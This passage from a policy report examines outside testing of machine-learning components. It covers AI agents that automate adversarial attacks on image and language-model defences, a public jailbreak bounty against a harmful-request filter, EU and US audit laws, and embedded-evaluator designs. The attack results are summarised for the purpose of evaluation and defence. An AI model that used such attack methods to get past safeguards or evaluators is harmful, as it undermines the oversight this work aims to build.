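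Reusing evaluations could save more. By 2006, 22 countries had agreed to recognise Common Criteria certificates up to EAL4, so a vendor did not need a new evaluation for each market. Lawlor similarly advises companies to build on cryptographic modules that have already passed, rather than validate their own. If the road-sign firm sells the same classifier to three vehicle makers, one test could serve all of them.

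But the reusable part of the result covers only the classifier, so each vehicle maker would still need a shorter test of the classifier in its own car. A maker that retrains the classifier on its own images has a different component, which needs a new test. Reuse also means that any weakness the evaluator missed would be in all three makers' cars.

It would be most practical to put the duty on the integrator, here the vehicle maker, because it has the money, knows the rest of the car and decides whether to use the classifier. If it sells 100,000 cars a year with the firm's component, the £90,000 testing bill comes to 90p a car. The vehicle maker could still pass the bill back to the firm by paying less for the component, but a rule could forbid this by requiring the vehicle maker to commission and pay for the test. The vehicle maker could also avoid the bill by buying from a large supplier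 with an existing test report. That is harder to prevent, though reusable reports would help a small firm that has already won one customer.

### AI agents as evaluators

An AI agent that could design adaptive attacks would lower the largest part of the fee, which is specialists' time. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could design such attacks. It gave them the code of 51 published implementations of image defences and asked for altered images that the defended model would misread. An attack counted as a success if it cut the model's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

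The best agent in the March 2025 version of the paper, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded against 11 of the 51 defences, or 21%. It got 31 running in a usable form, obtained gradients from 22, and made a simple one-step attack work on 13. When a defence scrambled its gradients in a way that misled the attack, the agent never found the fix. It did worse with old software, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of one programming library. Model use cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

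By July 2025, Carlini and colleagues had raised the success rate to 30% with Claude Opus 4, and to 37% with several agents combined. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so agents in December 2026 can probably do better. An attack also counted as successful only if it cut accuracy to below half its normal level, which is more than a customer needs. To refute the road-sign firm's claim of 80% robust accuracy, an agent only has to push accuracy below 80%, rather than below 48%, which is half of the normal 96%.

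The low price does not include the work of preparing a defence for testing. Carlini and colleagues found 211 papers with suitable defences and public code, but could reproduce only 46, mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions. A supplier that provides a working copy of its component therefore saves the evaluator a lot of money.

Agents have gone further with language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents received a library of more than 30 published attack methods and improved on them by trial and error. Their best method, developed on other models, succeeded every time against Meta SecAlign, the defence that had also failed in the 2025 retest. The best earlier automated method succeeded 82% of the time. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning known ideas, and agents without the library did much worse. *Claudini* proposes this kind of automated search as the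 minimum standard for testing a defence.

*AutoDojo* (2026) tried an automated adaptive attack on five defences against prompt injection that had held up against fixed attacks. It got through four of them, but the fifth, Progent, held. Skilled people matter most for testing defences that survive automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that code has long found harmful inputs for image classifiers better than people can, but in 2025 expert humans still routinely outdid automated attacks on language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that the move to language models has made robustness harder to define and measure, which suggests that demand for skilled people will grow.

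It is sensible to have agents attack components first and send only the survivors to specialists. Suppose an agent test costs £500 with preparation, breaks 200 of the 560 weak components that reach it, and rejects no robust ones. Testing all 750 components costs £375,000. For road-sign classifiers, this avoids 200 specialist tests at £60,000 each, saving £12 million. For the photo sorters, where a full test was far too expensive, agent testing alone prevents £1 million in losses, which is more than it costs.

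Agents would also ease the shortage of evaluators, but not end it. At 20 specialist days per test, 750 tests take 15,000 days, a year's work for about 75 people. If agents remove 200 components first, the remaining 550 still need about 55 people. Those people must be able to tell a robust component from one that the agent failed to break only because the software was old or the gradients were scrambled.

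Developers can run the same agents before they submit a component. This improves security and may be the cheapest improvement available to a small firm. But once every developer has repaired whatever a public agent finds, customers learn very little from a pass against that agent. An outside evaluator would then need attacks that the developer has not seen, and those will cost more than £500. Criminals can run the agents too. This raises the chance $a$ that somebody exploits a weak component, so tests become worth paying for in more uses.

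## Do AI laws already require outside testing?

No AI law in the European Union or the United States clearly requires an outsider to attack an ordinary ML component. The EU AI Act requires an outsider to assess some high-risk systems, but the outsider has to run tests only if the developer's own tests are unsatisfactory. Illinois requires outside auditors to check compliance, but only at the largest AI companies. A Massachusetts bill would require outside evaluation of those companies' models, but it had not passed by early December 2026.

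### The EU AI Act's routes for high-risk systems

Article 15 of the AI Act covers many of the same topics as the road-sign firm's security case. The article requires "high-risk" AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The article sets no minimum robust accuracy and does not specify who should run test attacks.

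Article 43 of the EU AI Act determines who checks an AI system. It sets out several routes, some of which involve a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. The text comes from the European Commission's *Article 43*, an online copy of the provision with a summary, and the dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

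| High-risk system | Who judges it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, with official standards fully applied | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, with standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
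| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law names | 2 August 2028 |

Under a procedure called internal control, a developer assesses its own system by checking its quality management system and examining its technical documents, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* shows. A company that sells an ML component for keeping a water supply safe could therefore run its own attacks on the component, write the report and approve the result. The Commission can move such uses to assessment by notified bodies without a new act of parliament, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

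A 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed these dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the changes. According to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

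The delay could increase outside review of biometric systems. Their developers may use internal control only if they have applied official standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. If neither exists for robustness by December 2027, these developers will need a notified body. The Omnibus also amended Article 43, so suppliers will need to check the current text for the details of their route.

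### When a notified body runs its own tests

A notified body is mainly an assessor. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it first examines the developer's documents and can demand more evidence or further tests. If the developer's tests do not satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate".

Whether this rule requires outside testing depends on the skill of the examiners who read the documents. If an examiner with no experience of attacking AI systems accepts a weak test, no outsider will test this one that way.

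The notified body also gets less access than a good attack requires. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It gets the model's weights only on a reasoned request, after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking and found them insufficient. This order works well for finding triggers, such as yellow squares, that an intruder has planted in the training images. It works badly for adaptive attacks, because a developer could insist on weeks of queries before releasing the weights, though it may share them sooner.

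A developer may choose its notified body, but must declare in writing that it has not applied to another one for the same system. This makes it harder to hire several bodies and submit only the most favorable report. For systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body instead.

The procedure also covers changes after approval. The developer must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the system needs a new assessment. The body also audits the developer's quality system periodically and may run additional tests during these audits. Under Article 43, any substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a system that keeps learning in use may change without one in ways the developer specified in advance. An attacker could try to influence that learning,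 so the specification would need a threat model.

Notified bodies that already assess products under other laws can have the same powers over the AI in those products. For example, if medical device law requires a notified body to assess a classifier that reads scans, and the body finds the manufacturer's attacks on the classifier too weak, the body must run its own tests. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid outside assessment by following all the relevant standards. For a high-risk AI system, they can do this only if they also follow standards or specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements.

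### Components the Act does not reach

None of these routes applies to the road-sign classifier. The AI Act puts vehicle law in a separate section of its list of regulated products, and Articles 15 and 43 do not apply directly to products in that section. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new AI rules under vehicle law. Cars already have their own approval process, which includes cybersecurity.

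The legal requirements for AI in other products depend largely on whether it counts as a "safety component", a term the European Union narrowed in 2026. A system now has a safety function if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system intended only for convenience, user assistance or better performance does not, even inside a regulated product. The supplier's description of a component therefore matters more than before, but an attacker can exploit the component however the supplier describes it.

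The list of high-risk uses also mostly reflects how an AI system could harm people's safety or rights and, like the ISO 26262 ratings, takes little account of attackers. For example, it includes credit scoring but exempts financial fraud detection systems, which criminals have an obvious reason to attack.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, helps developers comply with them. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test models that pose "systemic risk", in addition to running their own tests.

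There are two exceptions. A company needs no external evaluator if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. Nor does it need one if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception prevents a shortage of evaluators from halting releases, but it also means that outside testing may be missing where expertise is scarcest.

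The Code calls for the robustness test itself to be independent, which the rules for high-risk systems seldom do. But according to the European Parliament, only official standards give a developer a legal presumption of compliance, although the Commission presents the Code as a comparable practical tool. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

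### Illinois requires an audit of promises

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Its House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law covers "frontier" models, which take more than $10^{26}$ calculations to train. The audit requirement applies to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

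From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must hire an auditor every year to determine whether it has "substantially complied" with the law. Among other things, the law requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess these risks. If the developer promises in the framework to have outsiders test a model's safeguards by attacking them, the auditor should check that the tests took place, but the developer largely decides how much testing to promise.

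The law's rules on independence, access and publication are fairly detailed:

- **Independence:** neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
- **Competence:** the auditor must have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.
- **Access:** the auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may restrict copying and note-taking, or insist that the auditor read the material on site.
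- **Publication:** within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted version to the state.

The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system, so the auditor still has an incentive to be lenient. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. They are at most $1 million for a first violation, or 0.2% of revenue for a developer at the threshold, and $3 million for later ones.

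The law firm Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to qualify under the rules at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Cooley, another law firm, describes the audit as a review of compliance, internal controls and governance, so an auditor could apparently complete it without trying to defeat any safeguards.

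### California and Virginia start with the auditors

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53 of 2025, requires no independent audit. Legislators had planned to require one from 2030 but dropped the idea before the bill passed, according to the Assembly committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025).

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises two laws the state passed in 2026 about the people who would carry out outside testing. Under SB 813, a state agency is to convene working groups that will set standards for "independent verification organisations". AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. By this account, neither law requires a developer to hire a verification organisation or an auditor. A laboratory that attacks classifiers might have to register, depending on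 how the state defines an audit.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of such organisations and recommend legislation, which lawmakers could consider in early 2027. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that gave evidence on the California measures, sees these efforts as groundwork for audits. It makes some sense to establish the organisations before requiring audits, since security certification schemes have had long waits for trained reviewers. For now, though, these laws don't require any developer in either state to submit to a test.

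### Massachusetts would make the evaluation independent

The Massachusetts Senate has gone further than any of these states. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the Senate passed an economic development bill on 24 July 2026 that includes Section 164, on independent testing of the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version has no such provision. Negotiators from the two chambers were still working on a joint text in early December, and the bill will lapse if they do not finish by 5 January 2027.

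The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment of 23 July, separates the auditor's job from the evaluator's. Each large developer would need a yearly compliance audit, on terms very close to those of Illinois, and an independent evaluation of its models at least once every 120 days. The evaluators would assess each type of catastrophic risk, taking account of the model's capabilities, the threat models and the developer's safeguards. They would also review the developer's risk report and state whether they disagreed with it.

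Under the amendment, auditors would get the necessary materials. Evaluators would also get the developer's most capable models and could question the company, which would have to give reasonable answers. The amendment does not mention attacks, weights or gradients. An evaluator could hardly assess safeguards properly without trying to break them, but one that did little more than read documents might be able to argue that it had met the duty.

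To improve evaluators' incentives, the amendment includes several remedies similar to those in the Gujarat experiment. Evaluators would have to be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer, and certify this and their sources of funding to the attorney general. They would publish their own reports, with limited redactions, rather than leave that to the developer. The attorney general would arrange public or pooled funding if the legislature provided the money, and could rate evaluators partly on their record of finding real problems. Developers would still choose their evaluators and, until another source of funding existed, could pay them directly at market rates.

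The timetable is awkward. The evaluations could begin as early as 1 January 2027, but the attorney general would have a year from the act's effective date to develop standards for evaluators' qualifications. That date is also before the negotiators' deadline, so a late agreement would probably need a new start date.

### Federal bills

The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would both require outside scrutiny of AI companies, but neither is law. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and submit to independent audits, according to *What They're Saying*, from Trahan's office. As introduced, it would also have created a uniform national standard for auditing and reporting, according to Capitol Releases. By December 2026, Trahan had revised it so that it would not override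 stronger state laws, the news outlet Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that Transformer also describes, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

### The dispute over mandates

Supporters of outside testing argue that disclosure alone leaves companies to describe their own safety. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, quotes an expert report for California on how tobacco companies distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. ARI adds that without strong outside verification, officials may be able to enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. Developers' past robustness claims support this argument, since most of the errors that retesters found would not have been visible in a published summary.

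*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, defends California's more gradual approach. Acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure produces evidence for better rules later. But the report also recommends that California strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models, so that officials can verify what companies disclose.

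The companies disagree about what outsiders should do. In September 2026, OpenAI endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI had never before supported a federal mandate for third-party assessment. A month earlier, OpenAI had opposed the Massachusetts provision. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, describes that proposal as an attempt to set the strictest state safeguards in the country.

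Anthropic supports the Massachusetts evaluations and is at odds with other large technology companies over them, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Drecksler (2026), in *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations*, reports that OpenAI told the negotiators to copy Illinois instead, and later said it wanted independent assessments handled at federal level. A company can therefore sincerely support independent audits and still oppose a state law that has outsiders evaluate its models every four months.

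Google objects that no testing standards exist, which leaves both the results and compliance uncertain. This is a real problem for developers, who need to know whether they have obeyed the law. Since a fixed list of attacks makes a poor test, regulators could standardise what evaluators must be able to access, record and publish, and let them choose the attacks.

Two trade groups, CCIA and SIIA (2026), opposed a separate audit amendment in the Massachusetts House on practical grounds. The amendment would have applied from January 2027, or 90 days after a developer first qualified. That is a short time for an audit that few firms have the skills to carry out.

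The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, sees benefits in outside assessment but worries about how legislators will design it. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise. It also warns that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend, and that experts have reached little agreement on which risks matter most. The center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) adds that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the main causes of risk or protect AI companies more than the public.

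New York City's 2021 law on automated hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. It requires a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor, but only for tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. An employer can therefore conclude that its tool is exempt because a recruiter still makes the decision. The audits compare how a tool treats different groups and involve no attacks, so they are weak evidence about how well a robustness mandate would work. But the law does show that a mandate's effect depends heavily on how it defines what it covers. If a robustness rule applied only to components that control a car on their own, a vehicle maker could skip the test by arguing that the car also relies on a map or a driver.

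Compliance audits may also be easier to pass into law than model testing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws and bills up to June 2026 by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had stalled, while modest ones close to existing industry practice had become law. Auditing a company's compliance with its own framework is a smaller change than letting outsiders attack its best model.

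### What the laws mean for an ordinary component

The road-sign firm, with revenue of £1.5 million and one small classifier, is far below the thresholds in Illinois and Massachusetts. The EU AI Act leaves its classifier to vehicle law. If the firm sold a version that read medical scans, a notified body might have to approve it. If it sold face recognition for identifying people in a crowd, it would need a notified body at least until the missing standards were in place. In both cases, the notified body would have to attack the classifier itself only if it found the firm's own tests inadequate.

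Vietnam may have the broadest requirement. According to Cooley, its AI law requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes. That could cover an ordinary component if the government classed the system containing it as high-risk. But independent testing need not include attacks, so a vehicle maker that wants a capable outsider to attack the classifier will, for now, have to write that into its contract with the firm.

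## Which designs lie between self-testing and a full external mandate?

At least seven arrangements lie between a developer testing alone and an outsider running the whole test. In most of them, the developer's staff do much of the attacking, while someone outside reads their records, repeats part of their work or tries new attacks. These arrangements could catch many weak tests if the outsider knows how to attack a model and someone is required to act on a bad result.

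The table shows how each design might work for the road-sign classifier. A contract or a regulation could change any of the entries.

| Design | Who attacks | Who pays | Who sees the results | Who can block acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red team outside the product line | The firm's staff | The firm | The firm's senior managers | The firm's safety director |
| Internal test with outside review | The firm's staff | The firm or vehicle maker | The reviewer, including failed attacks | The vehicle maker, on the reviewer's advice |
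| Witnessed or replicated sample | The firm's staff, then an outsider on a sample | The firm or vehicle maker | The outsider and the vehicle maker | The vehicle maker |
| Random spot check | An outsider, on components drawn by lot | A levy or central fund | The regulator | The regulator |
| Bug bounty | Anyone who joins | The firm, for each valid break | The firm first | Usually nobody |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working at the firm | The evaluators' funders or a levy | The evaluators, then the public after redactions | Usually nobody |
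| "Test externally or explain why not" | An outsider, unless excused | The vehicle maker | The assessor | The assessor |

### Attackers inside, reviewers outside

A red team attacks its own organisation's products to find weaknesses. If its head reports to a safety director instead of the manager who wants to ship the product, the team has less reason to stop testing when the robustness figure looks good. It also has access from the start to the weights, the code and colleagues who can answer questions. But its members' pay still depends on the company, and customers learn only what the company tells them. A firm as small as the road-sign supplier may have one engineer who can attack a classifier and one boss, so it could not set up a separate reporting line in practice.

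An outside reviewer can make the team's results more credible. Before the test, the reviewer reads the plan and asks how the team will decide when to stop. Afterwards, the reviewer reads the log of every attack, especially the failures. In the Ensemble Diversity case, an experienced reader would have known that the attack ended too early from a log showing that accuracy was still falling when it stopped. A team could leave embarrassing runs out of the log, so the test server should record every run automatically.

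The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable AI models, calls this kind of review "confirmation". It is one of three functions that the forum assigns to third-party assessment:

- **Confirmation:** outsiders check how the developer tested and whether its conclusions follow. They may rerun tests, examine whether the tests measure the right thing, or trace the whole argument from evidence to conclusion.
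- **Robustness:** outsiders check a safety claim by different methods from the developer's.
- **Supplementation:** outsiders lend the developer skills or staff for its own tests.

A "robustness assessment" in this sense need not measure resistance to attack. An outsider who used a new method to test the road-sign classifier in fog would be doing a robustness assessment, while one who reran the firm's sticker attacks would be doing confirmation. The forum also counts "adversarial testing", in which people try to get past a model's safeguards, as a robustness assessment, and this comes closest to the independent testing that a mandate would require.

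According to the forum, people who review only the test design cannot catch errors that appear when the test runs. Those who review only the argument are less likely than attackers to find a new way to attack the component. Rerunning tests can expose coding errors, but it takes time and computing power, so assessors mostly rerun tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The firm's test would be a sensible one to rerun because its 85% result is close to the required 80%.

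Reviewers sometimes disagree with a company that has given them access. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Reviewing a later risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. METR published each review more than two months after the risk report, which would be too late for a vehicle maker deciding whether to accept a component.

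### When Boeing's staff acted for the regulator

The United States has long used internal reviewers under outside oversight to certify aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, lets manufacturers' employees approve much of the work on its behalf. At the time of the 737 MAX inquiries, roughly 1,500 Boeing employees worked under this scheme, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them.

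Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and some FAA staff who needed to know about the change were unaware of it.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. The panel also heard of undue pressure on Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

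*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the transport committee of the US House of Representatives, describes a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and found the outcome catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure. The report also describes cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

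Delegation was only one of the causes. Boeing also chose to rely on a single sensor and assumed that pilots would react quickly. Airlines had built up an excellent safety record over decades of delegated approval, and the FAA could hardly have done all the work itself. The inquiries are therefore better evidence about when delegation fails than about delegation in general.

The FAA depended on Boeing to tell it what had changed, and the people who knew about a problem worked for the company that would have to pay to fix it. Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that lets the FAA approve the people who act on its behalf, assigns them FAA advisers and penalises managers who interfere with their work.

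If the vehicle maker relied on an internal red team at a large supplier, it could copy these protections into its contract. The contract would require the supplier to report every change to the classifier and to let red-team members speak to the vehicle maker's assessor without asking permission. The assessor would also need the time and skill to try some attacks. Otherwise the supplier's staff would decide what to test and what to tell the assessor.

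### Samples, spot checks and bounties

An outsider who watches the firm's test can confirm that it took place, on the right version and with the stated settings. Replicating a sample provides more evidence, and the sample can be small. The firm reports that 850 of its 1,000 test signs survived its attacks. Suppose that 50 of those 850 actually failed and the firm misreported them. If the outsider picks $m$ of the 850 at random and reruns the firm's attacks, the chance of hitting at least one false result is about

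$$1-\left(1-\frac{50}{850}\right)^m,$$

which reaches 95% at $m=50$.

This exposes a false report but not a weak attack. To check for a weak attack, the outsider could design a stronger one and try it on the same 50 signs. The claim of 80% robust accuracy allows 50 more failures among the 850 signs, or about three in the sample. A classifier that only just met the claim would fail on eight or more of the sampled signs less than 1% of the time. If the new attack could cut robust accuracy to 65%, the sample would include at least eight failures over 90% of the time. Sampling saves computing time and printed stickers, but a specialist would still need days to design the attack.

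With random spot checks, outsiders fully test only some components. In the earlier example, 750 components passed their developers' tests, and 560 of them were weak. If a regulator tested one in five at £60,000 each, it would cost £9 million, compared with £45 million for testing them all. But the tests would catch only about 95 weak components and leave 465 in use. Most of the benefit therefore has to come from developers who improve their own tests in case they are picked, much as auditors in Gujarat knew that someone might repeat their readings. To strengthen this incentive, the regulator could respond to a failure by testing everything else the developer sells, at the developer's expense.

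A bug bounty pays outsiders for each valid break. It attracts people with unusual skills whom the developer would not have thought to hire, and it costs little if nobody succeeds. But a bounty with no winners is hard to interpret, because the best attackers may have been busy elsewhere or thought the prize too small.

Anthropic offered a bounty for defeating a prototype filter that blocks harmful requests to a language model and harmful answers from it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single method that would get most of a set of forbidden questions answered in detail, and nobody found one. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a revised filter that refused fewer harmless requests, and within about a week four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge.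 The second result does not refute the first, because the filters differed, but a customer who had seen only the bounty results would probably have been too confident about the revised filter.

A bounty would work less well for the road-sign classifier. Participants would need a copy of the classifier or a way to query it, and few could test stickers on a moving car.

### Evaluators inside the company

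Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every company building the most capable models should give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and promises, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei points to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. These duties combine auditing and evaluation but do not include the power to stop a release.

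Amodei committed Anthropic to the plan immediately, regardless of what its competitors did. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that the evaluators will have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and may publish findings without Anthropic's editorial control. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team had begun receiving this access by 15 October. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic gave the six employees equipment and workspace.

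Two critics quoted by Krywko expect such evaluators to lose their independence. Maurice Chiodo, the AI auditor, imagines them joining the staff for Friday drinks and eventually finding it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Chiodo and Edwards also object to Anthropic's right to redact. Amodei limited that right to material that is proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive, and ruled out removing a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a proposal that starts with a right to withhold information has already failed on safety. Edwards expects companies to redact for political and commercial reasons, whatever technical reasons they give.

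The first results partly support the objection about redaction. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They were studying how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

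METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, and list important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers know that something is missing, but have to trust METR's judgement on much of the evidence. For a robustness test, a customer could limit in advance what the firm may redact. The firm might keep its training methods secret but would not be allowed to remove the robust accuracy, the threat model or the number of days the evaluators spent.

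An evaluator's need for future access is harder to deal with. In an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies could not veto the public report. But until a company approved its non-public information for inclusion, it could withdraw without any announcement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that the evaluators' need for good relations with the companies affected the pilot's design and their judgement calls. For example, they challenged few redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, though they stand by their conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but a customer should not let a developer withdraw silently, because a bad early result is the most obvious reason to withdraw.

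According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment but used free access to the company's models. METR also receives free access from other AI companies and uses it for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A public fund could pay for this access, although only the developer can provide its internal models.

Amodei now wants the law to require some of these arrangements. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists embedded evaluators and a separate requirement for testing and auditing among five principles for legislation. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has also proposed that someone rate evaluators and assign them to developers, so that companies cannot pick the most lenient one. Assignment would not prevent the friendships that may form afterwards. Rotating the evaluators might help with those, but it would lose some of the knowledge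 that makes embedding useful.

### How much the outsider takes on trust

Two outside reports can look alike even if one evaluator checked everything and the other mostly believed what the company said. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such reports.

At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly comment on the properties of a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4, which are not yet feasible, remove further assumptions until the auditor can rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They also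 want companies to start trials of the two higher levels.

In a test at something like AAL-1, a laboratory might attack the copy of the road-sign classifier it receives and take the firm's word that the same version goes into cars. At something like AAL-2, the laboratory would also check the release records and interview the engineers. Neither level specifies how hard the laboratory has to attack, so the report still needs to state the attack budget.

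### Test externally, or explain why not

One design makes an outside test the default but lets a developer go without one if it gives a good reason in the assurance case. British listed companies have long worked under a similar rule for corporate governance, which lets them depart from a code if they explain why to shareholders. The exceptions in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models work in much the same way.

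The rule suits a field whose components differ so much. A vehicle maker might explain that its cars take stop signs from a map and use the classifier only as a cross-check, so a missed sign does no harm. An assessor can verify this explanation. If the maker instead argued that its engineers know the classifier best, the explanation would be much weaker, because the maker can give an outsider access to the weights and the engineers.

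Developers will learn which explanations for not running a test assessors accept, and copy them. The assessor therefore has to be able to reject an explanation, and should do so in writing. A rejected explanation would stay in the assurance case as an open defeater until somebody runs the test. If the developer judges its own explanation, the rule only adds paperwork to self-testing.

### The designs compared

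Nobody has tested these designs against each other on the same components, so the entries below are judgements. "Speed" means how soon a customer can get a usable result.

| Design | Skill | Access | Independence | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red team | High at large companies, often low at small ones | Full | Low | Low to medium | Fast |
| Internal test with outside review | The team's, plus the reviewer's advice | Full for the team, records for the reviewer | Medium | Low to medium | A few extra days |
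| Replicated sample | As above, more if the outsider adds attacks | Working copy of the test | Medium to high | Medium | Extra days or weeks |
| Random spot check | High if specialists do it | Set by the regulator | High | High per test, low overall | No delay for most components |
| Bug bounty | Broad but unpredictable | Usually black-box | Medium, since the developer sets the rules | Low unless people succeed | Weeks or months |
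| Embedded evaluators | High, but few people qualify | Nearly full | Medium, and may decline | High | Fast once in place |
| Test or explain | Depends on the laboratory | Set by contract | High if tested, low if excused | High if tested | Slow if tested |

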